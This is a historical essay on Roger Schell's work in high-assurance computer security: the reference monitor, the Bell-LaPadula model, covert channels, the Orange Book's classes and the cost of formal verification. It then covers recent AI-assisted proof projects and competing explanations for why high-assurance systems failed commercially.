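# Roger Schell on the decline of high-assurance computer security as a warning for AI safety research

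## Computer security research begun before the threat, 1967 to 1976

High-assurance computer security requires strong evidence, including formal (mathematical) analysis, that a system enforces its security policy even against a skilled attacker. The field took shape in the US military in the early 1970s, and Roger Schell was one of its founders. Schell, an electrical engineer from Montana, served 22 years in the military and retired from the Air Force as a colonel. He helped design the Orange Book, the Defense Department's criteria for grading secure computer systems. He then worked in industry for 28 years, where he designed the high-assurance operating system GEMSOS, and later became a professor at the University of Southern California.

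The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on the safety of advanced AI, published the interview *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research* in June 2014. In it, Luke Muehlhauser asked Schell whether he knew of anyone who had seen a security problem one or two decades off and started work at once because the solution would take that long. He meant "serial" research, in which each piece builds on the one before, so adding people cannot shorten it much. Muehlhauser suggested the computer scientist Butler Lampson's work as a possible example. Lampson described the "confinement problem" in 1973, a decade or two before anyone, to Muehlhauser's knowledge, detected an attack exploiting it in the wild.

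Schell's answer was "a definite yes", but he knew of few cases, and even in those, people had mostly not used the results when the challenge came. His main example was a chain of military work that ran from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s. He had already described it at much greater length in Jeffrey Yost's *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D* (2012).

### Time-sharing and the failure of patching

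Early computers ran programs in batches, one after another. An agency with secrets could lock the machine in a vault, admit only cleared staff and wipe the memory between jobs. Time-sharing, which spread in the 1960s, ended that arrangement. A time-sharing computer gives each user's program a short turn on the processor and switches between programs so quickly that every user seems to have the whole machine. The users sit at separate terminals, perhaps in separate buildings, but their programs and data share the same main memory, and only the operating system keeps one user's work separate from another's.

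Universities worried mainly about one program accidentally overwriting another. The military had a harder problem. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces it to 1967, when Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) told a computer conference that designers had to treat users' programs as hostile, and that blocking illegal reading mattered as much as blocking illegal writing. The same year, a defence contractor proposed renting out time on a mainframe it used for a classified aircraft project, and the Defense Department found it had no policy for such a case.

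The usual remedy, called penetrate and patch, was to hire a team to break in, fix the flaws it found, and repeat. Schell told Yost a second-hand story about a project at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, where engineers kept fixing the "last bug", only for the testers to find another. In the final round, the testers planted a trap door (a hidden way in) and told the sponsors that no amount of penetration testing would have revealed it. Test teams also took control of a Defense Intelligence Agency system from a distant terminal in 1972, according to *B2 Security Evaluation*, a history by Van Vleck, one of the developers of the operating system Multics.

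Careless programming was only part of the problem, because testing could not prove a system secure. A team that fails to break in has shown only that it did not find a flaw on that occasion, and an attacker needs just one flaw that the defender has not removed. Inspection could not prove a system secure either. Schell had learned at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that no general procedure can produce a full specification of what an arbitrary program does, a result he found deeply counterintuitive as an engineer.

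### The Ware Report and the Anderson panel

A task force led by Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation, a research organisation, began studying computer security in 1967. Its report, the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970), is usually called the Ware Report. The task force concluded that existing technology could provide acceptable security in a closed environment, where every user held a clearance and worked at a protected terminal over protected lines, but not in an open environment, with uncleared users at unprotected terminals. It advised against putting classified data on an open system unless the owner could accept a significant risk of accidental disclosure, and it called for research on open systems.

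That was a problem for people who already wanted such systems. Lipner, in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, gives the example of the Military Airlift Command, which moved cargo and passengers on mostly unclassified flights but occasionally had to classify a mission. By 1970 it wanted one computer to hold both kinds of data while uncleared staff used the machine. Multilevel security means keeping data of several classification levels on one system whose users hold different clearances.

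When Schell arrived at MIT as a doctoral student in 1968, he was interested in security, but his professors warned him off. Robert Fano told him that security suited students who wanted to remain students forever, because it had no answer. Schell wrote his thesis on operating systems instead. In 1971 the Air Force posted him to its Electronic Systems Division in Massachusetts and gave him a Pentagon request to let people with only Secret clearances share a machine with Top Secret data. He took the job unwillingly, thinking the problem had no solution.

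Schell's commanding officer pressed him to get expert support for the work, and he convened a panel that met six times between February and September 1972. James Anderson, a security consultant who had served under Ware, wrote up the results in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which set out the research and development that the panel thought the Air Force urgently needed. The panel estimated that doing without multilevel systems cost $100 million a year, and it proposed an $8 million programme.

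Those figures complicate Schell's "definite yes", because the Air Force's need was already partly present. By the panel's estimate it was already losing money, and it already feared Soviet sabotage of its software. The panel expected the danger to grow as enemies noticed how attractive Air Force computers were as targets, and commercial demand for the same protection was decades away. The case fits Muehlhauser's question better as an example of long serial research started early than as an example of research on a problem nobody yet had.

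### The reference monitor

The panel's programme centred on Schell's idea of the reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between every program and every piece of data. It has to meet three requirements.

1. It checks every access, so that no program can go around it.
2. It protects itself against tampering.
3. It is small and simple enough for people to analyse it completely.

A security kernel is the hardware and software that implement a reference monitor. In an ordinary operating system, a mistake almost anywhere may open a security hole. With a kernel, much less has to be correct, because the security policy holds even if the rest of the system is full of errors or was written by the enemy. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that the first demonstration kernel, which the research corporation MITRE built for a small Digital Equipment computer, the PDP-11/45, had about 20 subroutines and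 roughly 1,000 instructions.

Few experts believed in the security kernel at first. Schell recalled that at a workshop in Princeton, some took it for a kind of perpetual motion machine, while others said it was merely an operating system under a new name. The panel spent most of its time on other approaches, such as exhaustive testing, and accepted the kernel largely because nobody had anything better to put in the report.

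The plan was serial in Muehlhauser's sense. The first step had to be a mathematical model of the security policy, because without one there was nothing to check a kernel against. A kernel for a full operating system could come only after that. Schell thought the model was the greatest uncertainty, so he paid two groups, at MITRE and Case Western Reserve University, to attempt it in parallel. Parallel attempts improve the odds that a step succeeds but do little to reduce the wait for it.

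### The Bell-LaPadula rules

The better-known model came from Bell and LaPadula at MITRE. Their *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) described a computer as subjects (running programs acting for users) and objects (files, data and other programs), each with a level such as Secret or Top Secret. They defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information, and they wanted absolute rather than probabilistic answers about whether one could occur.

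Write L(s) for the clearance of a subject s and L(o) for the classification of an object o. Leaving aside the "need-to-know" categories that the military also uses, the model has two main rules:

- **No reading up.** A subject s may read an object o only if L(s) ≥ L(o).
- **No writing down.** If a subject can read object o₁ and at the same time write to object o₂, then L(o₂) ≥ L(o₁).

These are rules of mandatory access control: labels and clearances settle the matter, and an individual user cannot override them.

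The first rule also governs paper documents. The second makes sense as a defense against Trojan horses, programs that openly do something useful and secretly do something harmful. Daniel Edwards, an NSA member of the Anderson panel, introduced the term. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that ordinary operating systems could usually keep users' programs apart but could not stop a user with a low clearance from tricking a user with a higher one into leaking data.

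Suppose a clerk with a Secret clearance writes a useful text-formatting program and hides in it an instruction to copy whatever it formats into a Secret file that the clerk can read. An officer with a Top Secret clearance runs the program on a Top Secret war plan, and the program acts with the officer's authority. Under the first rule alone, the theft succeeds because the officer may read the plan and use the Secret file, and the clerk may later open that file. The second rule prevents the theft even if nobody discovers that the program is a Trojan horse. While the program is reading a Top Secret object, it can write only to objects at Top Secret or above, so the kernel blocks the copy. If the program opens the Secret file for writing first, the kernel blocks it from reading the war plan.

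Bell and LaPadula also proved that security in this sense is inductive. If a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted change leads from a secure state to another secure state, the system never reaches an insecure one. An evaluator can therefore check the finite list of rules for changing state instead of imagining every possible attack.

In practice, some programs had to break the second rule. The program that manages a shared printer, for example, has to read Top Secret files and also write to the queues for Secret and unclassified documents. Designers had to exempt such programs as "trusted subjects", and MacKenzie and Pottinger point out that each exemption added more software that somebody had to prove would behave correctly.

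### The confinement problem and covert channels

Lampson's 1973 paper started from a commercial case, in which a customer uses somebody else's computer service and wants to be sure that nobody can read or alter the data without permission. Schell agreed with Muehlhauser that this was an example of early research, but said the military had recognised essentially the same requirement years before, under the name of multilevel security. The military needed to protect secret data on a machine that people without clearance also used. Lampson contributed a term and something of a taxonomy.

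The record supports Schell's claim that the defence work came first. Working notes that Schell, Downey and Popek wrote between August and November 1972 list Anderson's study and the two modelling projects as already under way. MacKenzie and Pottinger also found that defence specialists knew of the phenomena before Lampson published. But Schell told Yost that he had taken the vocabulary of subjects and objects from an earlier paper by Lampson.

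The hardest part of confinement is the covert channel, a way to leak information through a system feature not meant for communication. For example, most systems lock a file while one program reads it so that another can't change it. Suppose a Top Secret program and an uncleared program can both open an unclassified file. The Top Secret program may read the file because reading down is allowed. During an agreed interval, it reads the file to send a 1 or leaves it alone to send a 0. The uncleared program keeps trying to write to the file, and interprets a refusal as 1 and a success as 0. Repeating this leaks the secret one bit at a time without either program breaking either rule.

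MacKenzie and Pottinger class this case as a standard covert channel, but Schell called it a plain flaw, because the lock is itself a piece of information that a high-level program can write and a low-level one can read. David Reed and Raj Kanodia at MIT removed the flaw with event counts, a coordination method that let a high-level program get a consistent reading without a lock that the low-level program could detect. Other channels, such as those that signal by making the processor busy or idle, were harder to remove. A 1976 analysis found that the confinement problem in its most general form is equivalent to the halting problem (whether an arbitrary program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. Engineers settled for slowing the remaining channels.

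### Multics, Intel and Project Guardian

Schell named two companies that had invested in security before most customers wanted it. One was Honeywell, which took over the commercial side of Multics from General Electric. Multics was a time-sharing system developed with MIT, and its designers wanted a "computing utility" that would serve many customers at once, as a power company does. Its hardware divided memory into segments, each with its own permissions, and arranged programs in nested protection rings, with the most privileged code in the innermost ring. Schell said he could never have believed in a security kernel if he hadn't seen segments at work, because they gave the kernel something definite to guard.

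Multics's designers said in 1965 that they were not building it to withstand spies, but Honeywell advertised it as safe for a company's most sensitive data. Schell's colleague Paul Karger broke into it, and the Air Force invited a Honeywell vice-president to watch a demonstration. When Karger printed out a password, the company's system administrator objected that Karger could have found it in the rubbish. The administrator then changed his password, wrote the new one down and handed it to the vice-president, and Karger printed that one too.

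Honeywell and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, split the cost of adding mandatory controls to Multics equally. Honeywell's engineers had predicted that jobs would take four times as long, but after some tidying of the code, the new version ran slightly faster than the old. The Pentagon's data centre eventually installed six Multics machines. Two of them held data at several classification levels, although only cleared people used the systems that held classified data.

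Multics found buyers, and its last installation ran until 2000 (Neumann, 2017). When Schell said the investment "was not particularly well-rewarded", he meant the return to the companies, for which he gave no figures. By Schell's account, they were decades too early, and the computing utility later came back as cloud computing, without much attention to security. His other example was Intel, which built Multics-like segmentation and rings into its x86 processors when transistors on a chip were scarce. Such hardware protects little unless an operating system uses it, and few did. GEMSOS used it, but as the product of a small firm it brought Intel little return.

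Even with mandatory controls, Multics lacked a security kernel. Its innermost ring held about 44,000 lines of code in 1974, too many for anyone to verify, and much of that code was there for speed. Project Guardian, which Schell started with Honeywell and MIT, was a plan to move everything inessential out of the ring and leave a kernel that met the three requirements. Schell assembled the funding from the Air Force, ARPA and Honeywell. He estimated that his whole security programme cost about $9 million between 1971 and 1976.

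Every year the research had to get past the office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, for which Rand had published the Ware Report. Schell remembered the office's objections changing from year to year. It first objected that a secure multilevel system was impossible, then that nobody had seen one running, and then that it would not work in the real world. Its last objection was that such a system, "even if successful, would not be useful", because sharing a computer among users wasted the machine. Air Force leaders saw no reason to pay for a solution that the Army and Navy would also use. Lipner adds that some believed industry would solve any problem worth solving.

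In 1976 the Office of the Secretary of Defense directed the Electronic Systems Division to stop its computer security research, and Project Guardian ended. Accounts differ on how far the project had progressed. Schell spoke of a formal specification and a fairly detailed engineering design, while Lipner, who had managed the modelling work at MITRE, writes that work on the restructured system stopped early in the design phase. Van Vleck adds that the project faced a technical obstacle, because the prototypes looked likely to halve the size of the kernel but noticeably slow the system, and the Multics developers had no resources to fix the slowdown.

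## The Orange Book and formally verified systems, 1977 to 2026

Research on security kernels continued after Project Guardian ended. Stephen Walker, who managed computer security work at ARPA, kept funding it, and by the late 1970s ARPA was paying for at least four projects. One was SCOMP, a secure communications computer that Honeywell had begun under Project Guardian and now extended into a small general-purpose system. Research contractors built all four, and Lipner points out that nobody had yet faced the problem of getting the results into products that ordinary computer companies sold.

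In the late 1970s Walker changed the Defense Department's strategy. The department would stop ordering secure systems from contractors and instead publish criteria for them. Companies would build products to meet the criteria, and a government centre would grade the results. One reason, according to Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, was that the department's custom-built systems grew harder to maintain each year as manufacturers discontinued the hardware and the people who understood the software left.

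Walker first proposed a self-governing office inside the NSA, without success, and then a centre in a civilian agency, the National Bureau of Standards. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, pounded his desk at the second idea, threatened to go to the President, and then offered to support the earlier plan. The centre opened inside the NSA in 1981 with Schell as deputy director. Vendors paid nothing for an evaluation, and products that passed went onto a list for government buyers.

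### The classes from D to A1

The centre published its criteria, the Orange Book, in August 1983. A rival proposal from MITRE would have let each developer choose requirements from a menu to suit the application. Schell argued against it, saying that procurement officers knew how to specify a purchase but could not judge competing technical designs, so they needed one ordered scale. His side won, and the Orange Book used labels modelled on bond ratings.

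The table below gives each class, the example intended for it in the 1982 draft, and the number of evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, from Lipner's yearly figures.

| Class | Main requirement | Example in the 1982 draft | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | None: for products that fail the other classes | None | Not counted |
| C1 | Users log in and can control access to their own files | Unix | 1 |
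| C2 | Individual accountability and audit records | Security add-ons for IBM mainframes | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory access control | A modified Honeywell mainframe system | 28 |
| B2 | A model of the security policy, a structured design, attention to covert channels | Multics with mandatory controls | 6 |
| B3 | Evidence that the system meets the reference monitor requirements | The Multics that Project Guardian would have produced | 5 |
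| A1 | Formal verification of the design | SCOMP | 4 |

The Orange Book set the lowest class in each division so that a company could reach it by improving a product from the top of the division below, and its authors expected vendors to move up through the classes. The centre's staff called B1 "training wheels". They thought customers would want mandatory controls once they saw them, and that vendors would then move on to B2 and above, where the interesting work lay.

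Even the lower classes gave vendors trouble. The 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF as a candidate for C2, but in 1984 it earned only C1, probably because, according to Lipner, it did not ensure that a new file was free of data left over from deleted ones. The published book had dropped the examples, so evaluators had to interpret the wording without them. In 1988 one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". By then evaluators were demanding detailed design documents even at C2 and B1, and vendors were hiring people to write documents that their own developers never used.

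### What an A1 rating proved

A proof that a computer is secure has to link a mathematical model of security to the machine code (or object code) that the hardware runs. Between the two are a specification, which describes what the system should do, and source code, which programmers write to carry out the specification and a compiler turns into machine code. A design proof shows that the specification fits the model, and a code proof shows that the program fits the specification. Class A1 required a design proof, done with an approved software tool, and relied on testing and informal argument for the remaining links.

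The gap matters because a small coding error can undo a correct design. Suppose the specification lets a program s read a file o only if L(s) ≥ L(o), and a tool has proved that this rule keeps secrets from flowing downwards. If a programmer swaps the two terms in the code by mistake, the kernel will let uncleared users read Top Secret files, even though the design proof is still valid.

The drafts had included a higher class, A2, which required code proof. In 1983, a page headed "Beyond Class (A1)" replaced it. Schaefer explains that defining a class beyond the state of the art made no sense, because it would have to be redefined if the technology ever caught up.

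Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who built one of the leading automated theorem provers, attacked this compromise in 1985. They wrote that a program with a verified design deserved no trust until somebody had shown that the running program implemented the design. They especially distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification, a practice they called a "travesty of mathematical proof". At the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, the specification and the code had already been "in a race to finish, and code won". The mathematicians then had to work out the formal specification from the finished program.

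Peter Neumann of the research institute SRI defended design proof. He said that by the time anyone had proved a whole system, the vendor would be three or four versions ahead. He also said that code proofs were irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so the quickest gain came from using proof to find design flaws. This is a good argument about where to put scarce effort, but it doesn't address Boyer and Moore's complaint about what a buyer could conclude from the certificate.

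The value of a design proof also depended on the security model it used. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary "System Z", which responds to any request by setting every label to the lowest level. Nobody can then read above their clearance, because no data is labeled above it. McLean claimed that this system would count as secure under Bell and LaPadula's theorem, but specialists disputed whether that refuted the model.

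### The price of proof

One early project, a network security program called the Encrypted Packet Interface, did reach a full code proof. It had a little over 4,000 lines, and MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate from the project that a specialist could verify 2 to 6 lines a day. At that rate, 4,000 lines would take one person between about three and eight years, assuming 250 working days a year, and fewer than 200 people had the skills to do the work.

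Kernels, meanwhile, had outgrown MITRE's small demonstration. SCOMP had about 10,000 lines of code in its kernel and another 10,000 in trusted programs outside it. At the same rate, a code proof for all of this would have taken one person 13 to 40 years. Schaefer attributes some of the growth to the field's switch from the term "security kernel" to "trusted computing base", which was vaguer and no longer required simplicity.

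Even proving a design took a lot of work. The tools that Honeywell used on SCOMP were slow and could not fully handle complex specifications, so its engineers did much of the analysis by hand. The team building Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network, wrote and proved each specification about three times before getting the level of detail right. Blacker's development began in 1984, and it received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

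### Seventy-six evaluations

SCOMP earned the first A1 rating in 1985 but sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3, and the company aimed for B3. Schell co-founded Gemini Computers, whose GEMSOS was another A1 product. By 1990 only Multics and SCOMP had completed evaluations as general-purpose operating systems at B2 or above, and Digital had just cancelled its A1 candidate.

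By then the centre had reduced its ambitions. A 1987 policy, promoted with the slogan "C2 by '92", required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems. The policy worked partly because most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2, so a government buyer could hardly find one without the rating.

Of the 76 evaluations in Lipner's figures, 60 were at C2 or B1. Only 15 were at B2 or above, including 4 at A1. A product that returned with a new version appears more than once, so the number of distinct high-assurance products was even smaller.

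European governments had meanwhile written their own criteria. British specialists in particular thought the Orange Book was wrong to tie security features to assurance, because a simple device with few features could not earn a high grade however thoroughly its makers verified it. The international Common Criteria, which replaced both the American and the European schemes in 1999, separated the two and so brought back something like the menu that Schell had opposed.

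The new scheme kept the heavy documentation. Independent researchers had begun publishing flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, and evaluated products held up no better than others. That result is weak evidence about A1, since hardly any products on sale had come near that level, but it damaged the case for evaluation in general. In March 2014, three months before Schell's interview appeared, the American branch of the scheme announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would test only specific features from then on.

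### Schell's six hard problems

In 2001 Schell published a list of "remaining hard problems", and he repeated it to Muehlhauser in 2014:

1. Verifying that hardware contains no trap doors.
2. Verifying that development tools, such as compilers, contain no trap doors or other malicious software.
3. Covert timing channels.
4. Covert channels in systems that encrypt data from end to end.
5. Formal methods for matching source code to a formal specification, and object code to source code.
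6. Denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable.

Many of these had already appeared in the Orange Book's page on what might lie beyond A1. Schell said he was disappointed in his profession and its sponsors, and that only hardware verification was producing valuable results.

He was too pessimistic about the fifth problem, the code proof that the Orange Book left out. By 2014 two projects had gone a long way towards solving it. One was CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code does. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) dates it to 2005 and counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software. The other was seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers proved in 2009 that its C code meets its specification. They later added proofs that it controls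 access and the flow of information.

seL4's proof took at least as much labor per line of code as those of the 1980s, and CompCert's took only somewhat less. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), seL4 took 22 person-years. The kernel has roughly 10,000 lines, so the rate was about 2 lines per person-day. CompCert took 6 person-years, or about 8 lines of compiler per person-day, and its 100,000 lines of proof are eight times the length of the compiler. The comparison is rough, because the projects proved different things and had to invent some of their methods. Still, the main gain in 25 years was that people could verify larger systems in more depth.

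DARPA, as ARPA is now called, tested the approach on vehicles. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS, 2012 to 2017) put seL4 and other verified software into a small drone and an unmanned Boeing helicopter. The organisers gave a team of professional attackers control of one non-critical part of the helicopter's software, and the attackers could not reach the flight controls. A failed attack proves little by itself, as Schell had argued about penetrate and patch, but in this case the result agreed with a proof.

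Neumann's worry about a moving target has also come true for seL4, because each new processor type or feature needs further proof. Proofcraft (2026), the company that maintains the proofs, didn't finish the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors until August 2026. That proof shows that, under listed assumptions, the kernel stops a program from learning information without authorisation. It doesn't cover timing channels, the third problem on Schell's list. Until June 2026, anyone who wanted the information-flow guarantee had to fix each program's share of processor time in advance for the whole life of the system, which Proofcraft admits made the guarantee hard to use.

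Some verified software is in commercial use. The German company AbsInt sells CompCert, and the Firefox browser has included verified cryptographic code since 2017. Lipner found that in 2014 BAE Systems was still selling a descendant of SCOMP, the only survivor among the systems evaluated at the high classes. Proofcraft aims some of its seL4 work at cars, but much of its funding comes from governments: Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, DARPA and a German state agency.

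### Proofs written by AI

Most of the labour in a code proof is in writing it. Checking it is easy, because a program called a proof assistant confirms mechanically that every step follows. Language models are well suited to this work because the proof assistant rejects any faulty proof they write, though their mistakes still waste time and money.

Early results were mixed. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Anthropic's coding agent could finish many complex steps alone but needed an expert to act as "project manager". In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* described two reasoning models that recognised a theorem as part of seL4's proof and then misused the specialised command needed to prove it.

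Progress since then has been fast. Lean (2026), a presentation on the Lean proof assistant, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified a safety checker for the programming language Move with Claude's help. The proof was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies, while Claude handled routine cases and repaired proofs that had stopped working.

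By July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) had reported an agent that needed no such help. Using Claude Opus 4.7, the agent proved all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a framework for reasoning about programs that run in parallel, and 217 more about Rust's standard libraries. Experts had already proved these lemmas by hand, so the agent reduced the labour needed but added no new guarantees.

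In the autumn, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The Russian news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives the details. The team started from existing tests that feed a program random input to try to crash it. Software converted each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash, and Claude then proved the statement. The proofs came to about 180 million lines in total, and a program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed.

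In November, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google used AI agents to prove properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging protocol (*AlphaProof Code*, 2026). One property is that an attacker who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging but not the rest of libsignal (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

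Both projects worked on machine code, which bears on two of the problems on Schell's list. His fifth problem had two halves, from specification to source code and from source code to object code, and a proof about the machine code covers both. It also reduces the second problem, because a trap door that a corrupt compiler inserts would be in the code being examined. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a reason for working on machine code. Leip's team proved the behaviour of a complete Linux program on the x86 processors used in most PCs and servers.

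If software can repair a proof whenever the program changes, Neumann's objection that programs are a moving target carries less weight. His other objection, that code proofs are worthless when the specification is wrong, has become more important. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue from their work at a verification company that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. "This program never crashes" is easy to state but falls far short of a security policy. The Signal proofs establish a much stronger claim, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust. SCOMP had about 20,000 lines of trusted code. This comparison makes SCOMP look better than it should, because its compiler and hardware also had to be trusted, and because other projects can reuse a description of an Arm processor.

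## Schell's 2014 explanation of the decline and the case against it

After Schell said he was disappointed in his profession and its sponsors, Muehlhauser asked what had held back progress on the hard problems and offered two guesses. Researchers and funders might prefer easier projects because those are more likely to succeed, even if they do less good. Or hard problems might need long-term effort, which existing institutions handle badly.

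Schell answered that nobody had applied substantial resources "in an informed way". He admitted this was not very insightful, since it only raises the question of why. He accepted part of the second guess, because American executives get less reward for an investment the longer it takes to pay off. But that is true in every field, and some long research efforts go ahead anyway. He thought computer security was unusual because powerful groups had an interest in not having high assurance.

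The Defense Department spent several billion dollars on multilevel security research between about 1980 and 2005, so Schell's claim about resources has to concern how the money was used. He made that complaint to Yost in 2012, saying that researchers sold proposals as if nobody had learned anything in 40 years.

Muehlhauser's second guess also has more support than Schell allowed. Schell told Yost that he had fought for a career path for computer security specialists at the NSA and lost. He said his centre's leading experts had all left within two years of the NSA merging the centre's work with communications security. In *NetTop Eight Years Later* (2008), Meushaw and Simard of the NSA give another example. In 1999 the agency's senior advisory board warned that the protection of the government's most sensitive systems was getting worse and demanded a solution within one year. To meet the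 deadline, the researchers chose technologies they already understood over new research.

### Commercial interests

By 2014 computer security was a multi-billion-dollar industry, and Schell argued that much of its revenue came from flaws in badly built products. His main example was the Black Forest Group, a consortium of very large international companies that discussed their common computing problems. It admitted only one company from each sector to avoid antitrust trouble. Its members had succeeded on an earlier problem by agreeing to buy only products that fitted a shared framework.

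In the late 1990s the group turned to electronic commerce, which relied on companies called certificate authorities to vouch for the identity of the parties to a transaction. A car company's representative pointed out that the company's electronic transactions in a single day exceeded the market value of VeriSign, a certificate authority. VeriSign could therefore never compensate the car company for a serious failure. The group designed a framework that made certificate authorities financially accountable and had them run on machines of roughly A1 quality. A large bank built a prototype with one certificate company, though without the high-assurance machine. Another big vendor then bought that company and declared its contracts void. According to Schell, the group decided that the vested interests against high assurance were too strong to fight.

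Schell attended the group as a technical adviser, so this account is a participant's memory. It is also his best commercial evidence, because these customers wanted high assurance and could afford it. But he only inferred the buyer's motive, because he could see no other obvious reason for the purchase. Even if he was right that the buyer wanted to stop the project, the buyer may have feared the financial liability more than the secure machines.

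His evidence about defence contractors is weaker. He had heard that a vice-president at an aerospace company told a researcher to "shut up and sit down" about a secure multilevel computer for office users. In this second-hand account, the company was earning hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars from each customer by solving the same problem again, and a reusable product would have ended that. An employee at another aerospace company told Schell directly that his bosses weren't interested because the customer wasn't insisting on A1 and they could make more money without it. Schell counted this as evidence of a vested interest, but it is equally evidence that the customer didn't ask for high assurance.

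Schell also blamed researchers, who need unsolved problems to work on. He said people had told him that researchers fought against making the Orange Book a national standard because it "dampened the interest in research". This account is also second-hand, although he remembered a conference panel on how the Orange Book had discouraged research. The organisers had not invited him to it. He also recalled an Ivy League professor who refused to make her students look for papers that weren't on the web, because she would lose students to other professors.

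Researchers could have had better reasons to object. Lipner later judged that the Orange Book had diverted much research into "blind alleys", including formal models of mandatory security.

Schell's remaining commercial obstacle was the fragmentation of research. He could cite MacKenzie and Pottinger's history as evidence that research had fragmented, but it offers little support for his view that the cause was commercial. Networks and personal computers had replaced the well-defined problem of securing a shared mainframe with many different problems, which would have scattered researchers even if nobody had profited from it.

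### Government interests

Secrecy and export controls are the best documented of the obstacles Schell described. He cited a 1985 Harvard paper by George Jelen, an NSA employee, on the tension between secrecy and open development of security technology. He also cited a 1991 paper by Paul Karger, his former colleague on the Multics break-ins, about the State Department's export controls on operating systems at classes B3 and A1. A company whose system reached the top of the Orange Book's scale could have trouble selling it abroad, even to close NATO allies.

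Another obstacle was what specialists call the equities issue. When an agency that both protects computers and spies through them finds a flaw, it has to choose between getting it fixed and exploiting it. Schell's source was a 2008 blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier, who described a long and heated debate inside the NSA. The conflict of interest is clear, but Schell didn't name a project that anyone had stopped because of it. Export controls are the closest example, since one argument for them was that secure computers in foreign hands would hamper American intelligence gathering.

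Schell also accused the NSA of discouraging customers from buying commercial products by promising better ones of its own. His main example was the Multilevel Information System Security Initiative (MISSI), a 1990s programme to add high-assurance protection to commercial computers. Schell told Yost that his company, Gemini, had 30 good prospective customers, all of whom decided to wait for MISSI. Because the NSA was building MISSI and also certified such products, MISSI's approval seemed assured, and Gemini could not offer the same assurance. According to Schell, neither MISSI nor any of several later NSA projects delivered a system evaluated at A1.

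Schell's account of losing the 30 prospects comes from his memory of his own business. His other evidence came through David Bell, co-author of the Bell-LaPadula model, who reported that Dan Schnackenberg of Boeing believed the NSA had used MISSI to put every A1 vendor out of business. In 2012 Schell told Yost that he couldn't say why these things had happened and was passing on reasons that others had given. Two years later he was firmer, and wrote that he had personally seen "that kind of activity".

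Meushaw and Simard agree that MISSI failed, but they blame cost, inconvenience and poor compatibility with other products. They took the failure as a reminder that users would not pay extra for higher assurance. Both accounts could be true, because a promised product can stop customers from buying alternatives even if it later proves unpopular. Thirty customers might have transformed a firm of Gemini's size, but would have been unlikely to persuade a large manufacturer to rebuild its products.

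Finally, Schell complained that governments spent billions on surveillance to catch attacks on weak systems and very little on building strong ones. He cited his own 2012 article and gave no breakdown of the spending, so the claim is best read as an expert's opinion about priorities.

### Lipner's market explanation

Lipner's simpler explanation is that hardly anyone wanted to buy these systems. The Orange Book assumed that commercial customers would value mandatory access control, but by 1990 it was clear that they did not. The government alone was too small a market to change how manufacturers built their products.

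Mandatory controls were also hard to use. Lipner cites the Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment, which tried them on email and, in his summary, found a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model "almost unusable". Suppose an officer reads a Top Secret message and wants to send back an unclassified reply saying only "I'll be there at three". Because the mail program has a Top Secret message open, the rule against writing down stops it from creating the reply. Either the officer has to go through a separate procedure to declassify a harmless sentence, or the whole mail program has to be made a trusted subject.

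Lipner gave a further reason in a statement printed in Neumann (2024), *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*. A major purpose of multilevel systems was to save people from needing several computers, but once personal computers were cheap, it was easier to give them several. This removed much of the saving that the Anderson panel had promised in 1972.

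In the same report, the security researcher Steven Bellovin calls multilevel security "a security dead end". An online shop has to protect each customer's data from every other customer, so it would need a separate compartment for everyone on the planet who might log in. Bellovin once tried to build a multilevel system at AT&T to protect sensitive company data. He gave up because moving information between levels required so many trusted programs, written by so many people, that he could not be confident in them.

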